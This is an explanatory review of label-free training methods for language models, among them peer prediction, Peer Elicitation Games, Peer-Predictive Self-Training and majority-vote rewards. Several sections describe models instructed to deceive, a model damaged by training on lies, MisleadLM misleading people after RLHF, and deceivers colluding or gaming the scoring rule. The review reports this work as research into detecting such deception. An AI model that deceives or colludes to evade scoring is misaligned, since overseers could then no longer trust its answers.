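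*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about doing without labels. Its measure, based on the models' internal representations, predicted performance trends in experiments with 52 language models. As Li and Cai point out, such predictions depend on particular assumptions about those representations, so a trend across many models doesn't guarantee that a given student will improve.

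### When student and supervisor err together

To measure shared mistakes, Goel and colleagues count two models as similar only to the extent that they agree more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Correlated agreement also subtracts the agreement expected by chance, but it calculates that from how often each answer occurs. Goel and colleagues calculate it from accuracy, which requires knowing the correct answers.

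In the experiments, students gained less on tasks where they already resembled their supervisors (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for those differences weakens it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

The students also learned correct answers from their supervisors on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. When the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, students trained on weak labels answered correctly 42.2% of the time. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, they answered correctly 71.9% of the time. A confidence term strong enough to make the student ignore its supervisor would preserve its correct answers where the supervisor is wrong, but lose those it learned from the supervisor.

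Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found strong overlap among smaller models too, using 15 models that estimated numerical quantities. Their average errors on the same questions correlated at 0.83 between models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Thirty answers from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not clearly more alike within a model family than across families, so choosing a supervisor from a different family than the student's may do little to make their errors independent.

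## Language models rewarded when their answers help predict one another's

In weak-to-strong training, the weaker model supplies the answers, so its mistakes end up in the stronger model's training labels. Qiu and colleagues use the weaker model only to estimate how likely one strong model's answer to a question is, given another strong model's answer, without having to decide which answer is correct.

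In the slides for their talk at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle: how many turns does a circle of radius 1 make when it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, because following the curve adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. They point out that even the person who set this problem for the SAT, an American college entrance exam, got it wrong in 1982. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that many others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to expect anyone to say 4. So whoever predicts the others' answers better probably knows more, and their predictions can be compared without knowing the correct answer.

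The method asks participating models only for answers, and a separate model turns those answers into predictions. If the participants made the predictions themselves and were rewarded both for predicting others and for being hard to predict, they could earn rewards by predicting honestly and answering at random.

### Scoring one answer by how well it predicts another

Each round of scoring has three roles. The *source* is the participant whose answer earns the score, and the *target* is the participant whose answer the source should help to predict. The *expert* is a third model, often much smaller, that estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

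log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

This is the *pointwise mutual information* between the two answers, or how much seeing one raises the log-probability of the other. The subtraction has the same purpose as the peer term, but it uses the expert's estimate of how likely the target's answer is without seeing the other answer, rather than a comparison of answers to mismatched questions.

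The expert makes its estimates from two prompts. The first contains three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which show how the two usually relate, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The second leaves out everything the source wrote. The method gives the expert the target's actual answer and measures the probability the expert assigns to that text, rather than having it write a prediction of its own.

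Suppose an expert can't solve the circle puzzle and thinks a participant has a 60% chance of answering "3" and a 40% chance of answering "4". It also expects participants to agree, so after reading either answer, it thinks there is an 80% chance that the target will give the same one.

| Source's answer | Target's answer | Probability without the source | Probability with the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
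| 4 | 4 | 40% | 80% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 4 | 40% | 20% | −0.69 |
| 4 | 3 | 60% | 20% | −1.10 |
| 3 | 3 | 60% | 80% | 0.29 |

Agreeing on "4" scores higher than agreeing on "3" because the expert already expected "3". This advantage doesn't help a correct participant in the minority. If one of four participants says "4" and the other three say "3", the "4" scores about −2.6 and each "3" about 0.2. These totals include each answer's score for predicting itself, as in the published algorithm.

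The subtraction has no effect on this ranking because every participant's answer serves as a target for every source, so the subtracted terms add up to the same total for all four answers. They cancel when the method compares answers to one question, just as GRPO cancels a peer term that is the same for a whole group. The ranking therefore depends only on how well each answer predicts the rest. Even without the subtraction, the method doesn't reward constant collapse. If every participant always answered "yes", the expert could learn that from the earlier questions and would predict "yes" whatever it read, so all answers would score about the same.

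Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can teach the expert what less informed participants will say. A source might write that the answer is 4 but that many people forget the extra turn and say 3. The expert could then expect a "3" from a careless participant, and the correct source would score well. This works only if the expert can understand the explanation and tell which participants are careless, which would be hard for a very small model.

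Real answers are also much longer than one number, and the score covers all of their text. In an example from the paper, a nonsensical answer about legal evidence lowered the log-probability of another participant's answer from −309.0 to −325.4, so it scored −16.4. Small effects on many words can outweigh the effect on the conclusion. If a source's phrasing makes each of 300 words 1% more likely, its score rises by 3.0, while raising the probability of the right conclusion from 40% to 80% adds only 0.69. The score therefore reflects the participants' reasoning, as Qiu and colleagues intend, but it can also reflect a shared writing style.

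### Turning scores into preference pairs

For each question, the method pairs the participants' highest-scoring answer with their lowest-scoring one. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then trains a model on these pairs to make the higher-scoring answer more likely relative to the lower-scoring one. To limit how far the model drifts, DPO uses a copy of it from before training as a reference.

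DPO uses only which of the two answers scored higher, unlike methods that weight self-training by the scores. A pair with scores of 30 and −17 therefore counts as much as one with scores of 0.2 and 0.1. If all participants reach the same conclusion, right or wrong, the model can learn only from differences in reasoning and wording.

### What the theorems cover

Theorem 1 assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Each participant has a private answer, which it can report honestly or change according to some rule. If everyone else is honest, no participant can raise its expected score by changing its answers. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score, because changing answers can't increase the information they carry about one another.

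The theorem also covers the experts. Each expert's reward is the logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the targets' actual answers, so honest estimates maximise its expected reward. The experiments don't use this reward, because the experts are already trained and stay fixed.

The earlier example of two reporters shows what the theorem does and doesn't cover. Each reporter is independently right 80% of the time, and "yes" is the true answer to half the questions. An honest "yes" from one therefore raises the probability of a "yes" from the other from 50% to 68%. The table gives the source's average score for several strategies.

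| What the source does | What the expert assumes about the source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | It is honest | 0.066 |
| Always says "yes" | It is honest | −0.069 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | It is honest | −0.205 |
| Always says "yes" | It always says "yes" | 0 |
| Reports a cue that the target also reports | It reports the cue | 0.693 |

Honesty earns more than both kinds of dishonesty when the expert expects honesty, although two participants that both swap their answers earn 0.066 again once the expert has learned to expect the swap. Reporting a shared cue earns about ten times as much as honest judgement. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because in its model a participant knows only its private answer and can't respond to anything else in the question. Participants that share a false belief can also be honest and all be wrong, as with Feng and colleagues' agents.

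Qiu and colleagues consider shared beliefs the least realistic assumption, since models learn from different data. Theorem 2 replaces it with a large pool of participants and experts whose beliefs all come from the same distribution. It guarantees that no participant can gain more than a small amount ε by abandoning honesty, with probability 1 − δ, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

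(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one answer can predict another, and L₀ limits how far two members' log-probabilities for the same answer can differ. A large pool helps because a lie designed to fool one expert is unlikely to fool most of the others.

The theorem requires far more participants and experts than the experiments used. Suppose a question has four options and everyone gives each of them a probability of at least 1%. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts, and even then the possible gain from lying exceeds the 0.066 earned by answering honestly in the example. For free-form answers of up to 1,024 characters, the same values of I₀ and L₀ would require about seven million of each. The proof has ε² where the theorem has ε, so the true requirement may be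 larger still. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and a small pool may work well in practice. But the theorem can't explain why it would, especially since a tiny expert's beliefs are unlikely to come from the same distribution as those of much larger participants.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches the honest equilibrium, or that a group of participants couldn't gain by changing strategy together. A participant also has no reason to report something only it knows, because that doesn't help to predict anyone else's answers. In the slides, Qiu and colleagues propose using a large, varied pool of participants to counter both collusion and concealment, but they say they aren't satisfied with this answer and regard it as more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

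### Recovering accuracy after training on lies

The training test used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine and law. Qiu and colleagues reworded multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write full answers, and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as each participant.

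They damaged a Llama model by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, originally 50.80%. They then tried to repair it with DPO on 120,000 pairs. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent after different amounts of damage and repair.

| Steps of deceptive training | Before repair | After 400 repair steps | After 1,600 | After 6,400 | Share of loss recovered |
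|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.10 | 43.75 | 47.75 | 47.70 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.45 | 38.41 | 43.49 | 44.08 | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.24 | 34.35 | 41.15 | 43.23 | 54% |

Qiu and colleagues say this recovered most of the lost accuracy, though in one of the three cases it recovered only half. Accuracy levelled off in the later steps but didn't fall, so the model was not exploiting the score at the expense of correct answers.

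The same training worked less well when a judge model chose the pairs by scoring each answer from 1 to 10. The 135-million-parameter expert beat both a judge of its own size and Mistral-7B, a judge about 50 times larger. This may be partly because small judges barely distinguish between answers. In a separate test, a 360-million-parameter judge gave both honest and deceptive answers an average score above 9 in every domain.

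Conditions favoured the repair, because three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model. Most pairs therefore probably contrasted a lie with an answer the undamaged model would give, and learning from them restored the model's earlier behaviour. The training had little effect when Qiu and colleagues applied it to an ordinary Llama model. The experiment is good evidence that a tiny expert can pick out lies told by a minority, but not that training on the score can teach a model facts its peers don't know.

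The experiment also did not test convergence, because the pairs were fixed before training began and neither the participants nor the expert changed afterwards. If the participants trained on one another's scores, each update would change the answers that the others had to predict. In the circle puzzle, if most participants said "3", the group would generate pairs that favour "3", and even more participants would say it in the next round. Qiu and colleagues list training all three roles together as future work.

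### Why a weaker expert may detect deception better

Qiu and colleagues found that the score often detected deception better when the expert was much weaker than the participants, although one would expect a more capable expert to give better scores. They tested experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters on participants with 2, 8 and 27 billion. In each test, all participants were copies of one model, each prompted to be either honest or deceptive. The researchers then used logistic regression, which turns a number into a probability, to predict from each participant's scores whether it was honest.

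Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5–20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked well when participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Adding participants improved its predictions further. The trend also held for MisleadLM, a model that was not instructed to deceive but had learned from training on human feedback to mislead people.

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror who hears an informant and must then predict what a defendant will say. The informant makes little difference to a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone. Weak jurors depend on the informant, so they gain more from honest testimony and are harmed more by false testimony.

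Suppose a strong expert gives an honest target's answer a probability of 90% before seeing the source's answer. An honest source might raise this to 95%, for a score of 0.05, and a deceptive one might lower it to 85%, for a score of −0.06. A weak expert might start at 30% and move to 60% with an honest source, for a score of 0.69, or to 15% with a deceptive one, for a score of −0.69. The gap between honest and deceptive sources is much wider with the weak expert. But if the target is deceptive too, a weak expert's dependence on the source could just as well reward a matching lie. The gap also can't keep widening as experts get weaker, because an expert that understands nothing will make the same prediction whatever answer the source gives.

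Qiu and colleagues also tried combining up to six experts. The combination improved most on its best single expert at predicting honesty when each expert's weight was inversely proportional to its size, so a model ten times larger counted a tenth as much. Theorem 2 gives all experts equal weight, and in the experiments other weights could make performance fall as they added experts.

A score that detects deception doesn't necessarily detect error. With an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation between the score and correctness was only 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in correctness. With an expert of 7 billion parameters it was −0.16, so correct answers tended to score slightly lower. The smaller expert did better here, but in another of the paper's tests weaker experts weren't always better.

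The correlations look much stronger when Qiu and colleagues average scores and accuracy over whole domains. The participants in this analysis were Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger models generally scored higher.

| Type of question | Correlation between average score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technology | 0.66 |
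| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

Averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. It also lets the differences between the three models raise the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the correct answer to a particular question gets the highest score. The contrast between subjects is easier to interpret. In mathematics, answers can be wrong in many different ways, while correct ones share a conclusion and often the steps that lead to it. In general knowledge, models may share a misconception, and an answer that repeats it then helps predict the others.

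Other methods that use no labels have similar difficulties. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets make such methods look too reliable, because no other feature in these datasets stands out more than truth. They built some datasets in which another feature stands out more, some with unbalanced classes, and some with questions that have no well-defined answer. None of the methods they tested, including some that train on easy labelled tasks, performed reliably on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

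### When several participants deceive

The theorems cover one participant deceiving alone, so Qiu and colleagues ran separate tests with one, two or three deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. They compared the scores of honest and deceptive participants in the same group. For the smaller expert, they also compared each participant's score with what it would have received if it alone had switched to deception.

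| Deceivers among four participants | 7B expert, same group | 360M expert, same group | 360M expert, one participant switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favours honesty | Favours honesty | Favours honesty |
| 2 | Favours deception | Favours honesty | Favours honesty |
| 3 | Favours deception | Mixed results | Favours honesty |

With the 7-billion-parameter expert, deception brought higher rewards than honesty once half of the participants were deceptive. With the smaller expert, honesty brought higher rewards on average in every group when one participant switched alone, perhaps because the larger expert was better at inferring one participant's lies from another's. This may be partly because the larger expert could learn from the earlier questions that both were lying.

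The result for a single switch matters most for the equilibrium, but preference pairs compare answers from different participants in the same group. With three deceivers, that comparison gave mixed results even with the smaller expert, so training on such pairs might not restore honesty. The test was also fairly mild, because the deceivers were told to lie convincingly but were not told to coordinate their lies. A group that agreed on its lies in advance would be much easier for the expert to predict.

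Enlarging the pool to make collusion harder quickly increases the compute needed, because every participant serves as both source and target for every expert. With 100 participants and 10 experts, each question needs 100,000 rounds of scoring. On Qiu and colleagues' questions, a run with just two 8-billion-parameter participants and one 7-billion-parameter expert took 20–80 hours of GPU time, compared with 10–30 hours for a judge of the same size marking a single model.

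### Judges that adjust their reports

In *Peer Elicitation Games* (PEG), presented by Chen and colleagues at NeurIPS 2025, three language models judge another model's answers. PEG has the convergence claim that Qiu and colleagues' method lacks, but for a simpler kind of learning. It adjusts only the judges' verdicts, not the models themselves, so nothing learned carries over to new questions.

The method splits each batch of eight questions into two halves. For each pair of judges and each half, it counts how often they gave each combination of verdicts and calculates the determinant of the resulting two-by-two table. A judge's reward is the product of the two determinants, summed over its partners. If two judges accept the same two answers in a half and reject the other two, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. If they do this in both halves, the pair adds 16 to each judge's reward.

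In each of ten rounds, the method multiplies the probability of each verdict by exp(0.1 × g), where g is how fast the reward rises with that probability, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If a judge gives "correct" a probability of 60% and g is 4 higher for "correct" than for "incorrect", one round raises that probability to about 69%.

Chen and colleagues state that with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the judges converge to a unique truthful equilibrium. A simple formula shows where this can hold. Suppose a judge faithfully reports a private verdict of "correct" with probability p and one of "incorrect" with probability q. With its partners' strategies fixed, its average reward is proportional to

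(p + q − 1)².

This is zero when p + q = 1. It is highest when the judge is always honest (p = q = 1), but it is equally high when the judge reverses every verdict (p = q = 0), an exception that Chen and colleagues mention in their proof. The honest equilibrium is therefore not unique overall, so they assume that the judges start close to honesty.

The proof also assumes that the reward is concave near honesty, so each further increase in honesty adds less reward than the one before. In the formula, the gains instead grow as the judge becomes more honest. Judges that start near honesty would probably still become fully honest, since the reward keeps rising until p and q both reach 1, but the proof doesn't establish this. The experiments also used a fixed step size of 0.1, whereas the theorem requires the step size to shrink.

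The exchange raised accuracy on all four question sets. ARC has an easy and a hard set of school science questions, and GPQA has very difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The table gives the accuracy of the majority verdict in per cent. In the agreement method, each judge adjusts its estimates to agree with the model that wrote the answers.

| Questions | Judges' original estimates | Agreement method | PEG |
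|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.18 | 88.57 | 91.78 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.68 | 77.52 | 87.01 |
| MMLU | 50.75 | 59.66 | 70.73 |
| GPQA | 9.15 | 16.52 | 22.54 |

PEG beat plain agreement by 3 to 11 points, but the determinant score may not be the reason. PEG also lets different judges learn from one another, while the agreement method pairs a judge with the model that wrote the answers. Rewarding the same three judges for plain agreement with each other would show whether the determinant score accounts for the gain. On GPQA, where each question has four options, PEG's accuracy was still below the 25% expected from guessing.

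On every set except ARC-Easy, accuracy tended to fall slightly as the batch size rose from 4 to 15, even though larger batches should make the determinants less noisy. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger batches contain more varied questions, which conflicts with their assumption that all questions in a batch are alike.

The paper also includes the judges' verdicts on a sample batch from ARC-Challenge. One question asked for an example of learned behaviour, and the model answered that a mouse runs from a coyote. All three judges accepted this wrong answer before the exchange, and two still accepted it afterwards, so the majority remained wrong. On another question, all three rejected a correct answer before the exchange and accepted it afterwards. Across the first six questions, two of the judges went from accepting four answers to accepting all six. Since five of those six answers were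 correct, the sample can't show whether these judges became more accurate or only more lenient.

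## Peer-predictive self-training: models that learn from a joint answer

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training* (PST), which appeared in April 2026, trains several language models without a separate expert model. The models answer the same questions, score their own answers against a joint one, and train on the result. By contrast, the method of Qiu and colleagues needs a separate expert model to score answers, and *Peer Elicitation Games* leaves the models unchanged.

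The models answer in turn. The first sees only the question, and each later one also sees the answers before it. PST treats the last answer as the group's joint answer, because the model that gives it has seen all the others. The order changes at random with each pass through the data, so that different models take the last position. With three models and five passes, a given model still has a 13% chance of never being last.

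Each earlier answer then receives a score:

r = log P(joint answer | question, own answer) − log P(joint answer | question).

This is pointwise mutual information again, but both probabilities come from the model that wrote the answer. The score r gives a weight of 1/(1 + exp(r/τ)), where τ controls how sharply the weight changes with r. With τ = 3, as in the experiments, scores of −3, 0 and 3 give weights of 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27. Each earlier model trains on its own answer, with the usual cross-entropy loss multiplied by this weight. The last model trains on the joint answer at full weight.

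PST is meant to change a model less if its answer already fits the joint one. But the score measures how much the model's answer raises the probability it gives the joint answer. Suppose a model gives the joint answer a 90% probability from the question alone, and 99% after writing the same answer itself. Its score is 0.10 and its weight is 0.49. A model that goes from 5% to 95% scores 2.94 and gets a weight of 0.27, so the model that already gave the joint answer a high probability receives the larger update.

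As with the separate expert's scores, small effects on many words add up. If a model's own answer makes each of 200 words 10% more likely, the score is about 19 and the weight falls to 0.2%. For long solutions, the weight could therefore often be close to 0 or 1.

### Which way the update pushes

PST's stated aim is to push a model towards the joint answer when the model's own answer predicts the joint answer badly. The weight fits this aim, but the training target doesn't. Cross-entropy on the model's own answer makes that answer more likely, so PST most strongly reinforces the answers that predict the joint answer worst.

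Suppose a model answers a question with "12" 60% of the time and "15" 40% of the time, and the joint answer is "12". Let "12" score 3 and "15" score −3. The average push on the log-odds of "12" is then

0.6 × 0.4 × (0.27 − 0.73) = −0.11,

multiplied by the learning rate. On average the model moves away from the joint answer.

If PST weighted all answers equally, the average update would be zero. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) shows this for any model that trains on exact samples from its own distribution. PST's weight in effect acts as a reward for answers that predict the joint answer poorly.

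Sampling at a temperature below 1 also pushes the model towards whichever answer is already most probable. At a temperature of 0.7, the model in the example would write "12" about 64% of the time, and the average push would shrink from −0.11 to −0.09, so the weights would still have the larger effect.

Either of two small changes would make the update match the aim. The model could train on the joint answer instead of its own, with the same weight, or it could keep training on its own answer with the sign of r reversed, which turns the −0.11 into +0.11. The algorithm, the main text and the appendix's implementation notes all specify the model's own answer, so a misprint in one formula can't explain the mismatch.

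The last model's update may be an exception. If its training input is only the question, it learns to answer alone what it first answered with the earlier answers in view, which would pass the group's knowledge on to it. If the input also includes the earlier answers, it is again just training on its own samples. The paper's phrase "standard next-token prediction" could mean either.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

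The theory section doesn't resolve the mismatch, because it leaves out the update rule. It gives each model i a capability sᵢ between 0 and 1, and gives the joint answer a strength v as a training signal. These change over time according to

dsᵢ/dt = a(1 − sᵢ) × max(v − sᵢ, 0),

dv/dt = b(1 − v) × (the largest sᵢ),

where a and b are positive constants. A model improves whenever the joint signal is stronger than it is, and by assumption nothing ever gets worse. The theorem then proves that every capability rises to a limit, and that models starting below the joint signal's limit end up level with it.

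These equations contain no scores, weights or answers, so reversing the sign of r throughout PST would not change the theorem. The equations also imply more than PST's developers claim. As long as one model starts above zero, v rises to 1 and so does every model's accuracy, which means that three models that were each right 1% of the time would eventually always be right.

An appendix defends the assumption that the joint signal starts out stronger than any single model. It treats reasoning as finding a path through a network of valid steps. A circuit of fixed depth can check every step of a proposed path at once, but finding a path is harder under standard assumptions about computation. This makes it plausible that a model can recognise a solution it couldn't have found. The argument doesn't show that the last model in the chain performs this check, or what any model learns from training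 on its own answer. The proof also has a gap, because it accepts that no path exists once one candidate path fails, although another might succeed.

### Results on three mathematics tests

The main experiment trained instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B together for five passes. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the three models, with answers sampled over ten runs at a temperature of 0.7.

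| Test | Content | Gain in accuracy | Fall in generator–verifier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulEq | Simultaneous equations | 3.0 | 39.8% |
| MATH-500-Numeric | Harder problems with whole-number answers | 2.2 | 27.1% |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic word problems | 4.3 | 26.0% |

The *generator–verifier gap* measures how much a model would gain from having its answers checked. One model, the generator, writes several answers to a question. Another, the verifier, picks the one it gives the highest probability. The gap is the accuracy of the picked answers minus the accuracy of the generator's first answers. The table uses the sum of the largest gaps for each of the three generators.

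Before training, the verifier that helped a generator most was usually a different model, which is PST's best evidence that the models can learn from one another. The fall in the gap is harder to interpret. The gap shrinks if the generator's first answers improve, but also if its answers become more alike, because the verifier then has less to choose from. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero, even if that answer is wrong. The verifiers also changed during training, and a worse verifier produces a smaller gap. Accuracy rose, so some of the fall probably reflects better answers, but the percentages don't show how much.

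The developers repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and accuracy again improved. They also paired a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a 3-billion-parameter one to test whether PST merely passes knowledge from a strong model to a weak one. Both models improved, the smaller one substantially. Learning from a stronger partner can't explain the larger model's gain, though it could explain much of the smaller one's.

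### Improvement without peers

If the weights push in the wrong direction, the gains may have come from something else. A language model can improve at mathematics by training on its own unfiltered answers, with no peers, rewards or scores. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had a model answer questions at a low temperature, trained it on those answers, and used the updated model to write the next batch. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average first-attempt accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 22.7% to 39.5%. The 22.7% was measured before this training, at the temperature that gave the model its best overall results, so a better choice of temperature doesn't explain the gain.

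Training on low-temperature answers strengthens a model's existing preferences. By itself, this would only imitate sampling at a lower temperature, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can reinforce confident errors as well as correct choices. They attribute the further improvement to shared parameters, through which learning from one answer changes the model's predictions elsewhere. Regularly updating the model that supplies the answers also helped. A student that kept learning from the original model reached 40.7% on MATH-500, compared with 65.0% for one that learned from its own latest version. PST also generates new answers in every pass.

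But this explanation works less well for the kind of model PST used. Only two of the nine models Li and colleagues tested showed a clear overall gain, and neither had gone through instruction training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 0.3 and 0.4 points on the first attempt, though differences that small may be noise.

Temperature could matter more. Without any training, choosing the best temperature instead of 1 raised the overall scores of those two instruction-trained models by 2.0 and 5.0 points, about as much as PST's gains. PST's tests sampled at 0.7 before and after training, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. As with PeerBC, training may just have made the models' answers less random. Testing the original models at lower temperatures would show how much of the gain this explains, and running PST with every weight fixed at 0.5 would show whether the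 scores that set the weights contribute anything.

Training can also damage a model without much change in its overall accuracy. Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers for five rounds and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, while the model grew steadily more confident. Accuracy on the fifth of its answers it was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

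Most of that extra confidence came from fitting each answer twice, and the rest from a sampling rule that drops unlikely words. With single fitting and exact sampling, the entropy of the model's answers stayed flat, though Sumit and colleagues ran that version only once. PST fits each answer once per pass and then generates a new one, so it avoids the main cause of the extra confidence. It also used a learning rate 200 times smaller. Its models may well have drifted less, but we can't confirm that from accuracy or the generator–verifier gap.

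### When the last model is wrong

No term in PST's objective compares the joint answer with anything outside the group. If the last model makes a mistake, the scores measure how well the other answers predict that mistake. The table assumes a score of 3 for an earlier answer that matches the joint one and −3 for one that doesn't.

| Earlier answer | Joint answer | Weight on the earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
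| Right | Right | 0.27 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.73 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.73 |
| Wrong in the same way | Wrong | 0.27 |

In the third row, the update as written protects a correct model from a wrong group by strongly reinforcing the correct answer. It does so only because it favours any answer that disagrees, and in the second row that answer is the error. Meanwhile, the last model trains on its own mistake at full weight.

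Repairing the update would remove that accidental protection. If the earlier models trained on the joint answer, a model with the right answer would learn the wrong one at a weight of 0.73. The method would then depend entirely on the last model being right more often than the models it corrects.

The order of answering makes this doubtful on some questions, because every later model can see an early mistake. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites experiments in which language models saw their peers' answers before revising their own. Agreement among wrong peers caused more harmful changes than agreement among right peers caused helpful ones. In tests of 23 models, measures that helped a model resist wrong peers generally also made it less receptive to correct ones. If the last model only copies the earlier answers, it adds no check on them,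 however confident the joint answer looks.

PST's published gains are averages over all questions, so they can't show what happens when the joint answer is wrong. Average accuracy could rise even if the models lost correct answers on those questions. A direct test would be to split the questions by whether the first joint answer was right and measure the change in accuracy in each group.

### Later methods that reward support from others

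Several methods published since PST also use other answers as a signal, but push training in the opposite direction from PST's update as written. One of them, *cross-model entropy*, rewards an answer when a separate model assigns it a high probability. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), this extends training without labels to open-ended instructions, where there may be no single final answer to compare. The separate model's errors then become part of the reward.

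*Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reuses the mismatched pair from correlated agreement. In its method, SRD, a model writes four solutions to a problem. Two are used as peers and two as training texts. At each word of the training texts, a frozen copy of the original model predicts the next word after reading each peer solution, and again after reading a solution to a *different* problem. The difference between the predictions shows what the peer solution adds beyond the general effect of having some solution to read.

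SRD changes a word's log-probability in the training target only if both peers change it in the same direction, and then it uses the smaller change. If one peer raises the log-probability by 0.8 and the other by 0.3, relative to the average change across the vocabulary, the target raises it by 0.3. The student learns to match this target while seeing only the question and its own partial solution, so a peer solution with a wrong final answer can still contribute useful steps.

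On three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, SRD raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 21.39% to 54.44%. GRPO with correct answers reached only about 23%. Unverified solutions seem unlikely to supply better information about correctness than an answer key, so SRD may mainly draw out abilities the model already had. Qwen3 has a separate reasoning mode, which was off throughout. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained much less, from 11.02% to 16.20%. If both peers make the same mistake, SRD keeps the change that leads to it, and two samples from one model may often make the same mistake.

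*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) bases each model's reward on a different model's answers. Each model writes several answers and earns a reward for each one that matches its partner's most common answer. The paper's analysis simplifies each question to one right and one wrong answer. On average, a model then moves towards the right answer if its partner is right more than half the time, even if the model itself is usually wrong, and towards the wrong answer if its partner is right less than half the time.

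Two models that are both usually wrong on a question therefore make each other worse, and this is more likely when they share errors. Yang and colleagues found that, before training, models from different families shared fewer errors than models from the same family. Same-family pairs quickly came to agree during training, while mixed pairs kept disagreeing on more problems and were more accurate for most of the run. Across seven tests, Co-RL improved on the original models by 3.0–7.9% on average.

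## Majority-vote rewards: agreement with no correction

*Test-time reinforcement learning* rewards a model for matching its own most common answer, whereas Co-RL uses another model's. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *TTRL* to improve language models on questions without an answer key, including the test questions. For each question, the model writes 64 answers, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label. GRPO then trains the model on 32 of the answers, with a reward of 1 for each one that matches the label and 0 for the rest.

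Voting works well when the wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose the model writes nine answers and each is right 40% of the time. If no two wrong answers are the same, two right ones are enough to win, and the label is right at least 93% of the time. But if all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer needs five votes, and the label is right only 27% of the time. Training then usually rewards the wrong answer, so the model gives the right one less often and the next vote is even less likely to be right.

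The table shows this for questions with one right and one wrong answer. The last column is the average change in the log-odds of the right answer under a plain policy-gradient update, before multiplying by the learning rate.

| Chance that each answer is right | Chance that a vote of nine is right | Average push towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | +0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 27% | −0.10 |
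| 30% | 10% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 2% | −0.15 |

### Large gains on small test sets

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless report large gains. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC (an easier competition) and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, the method did almost as well as training on the correct answers to the same questions. The trained model's individual answers were also more accurate than the original model's majority vote, so training did more than copy the first set of labels.

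Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels but 36.3% on the middle one. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training shortened them to 624 and raised the score by 45 points on the easiest level, compared with 17 on the hardest. A model that does worse on easier problems and writes such long answers may often fail to finish or to state its answer properly. Voting can correct this even if the model learns no new mathematics.

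On AIME, the initial vote gave the right label for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. A wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0 when the label is also wrong, as long as the two differ. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit" and conclude that the rewards are reliable even on hard questions.

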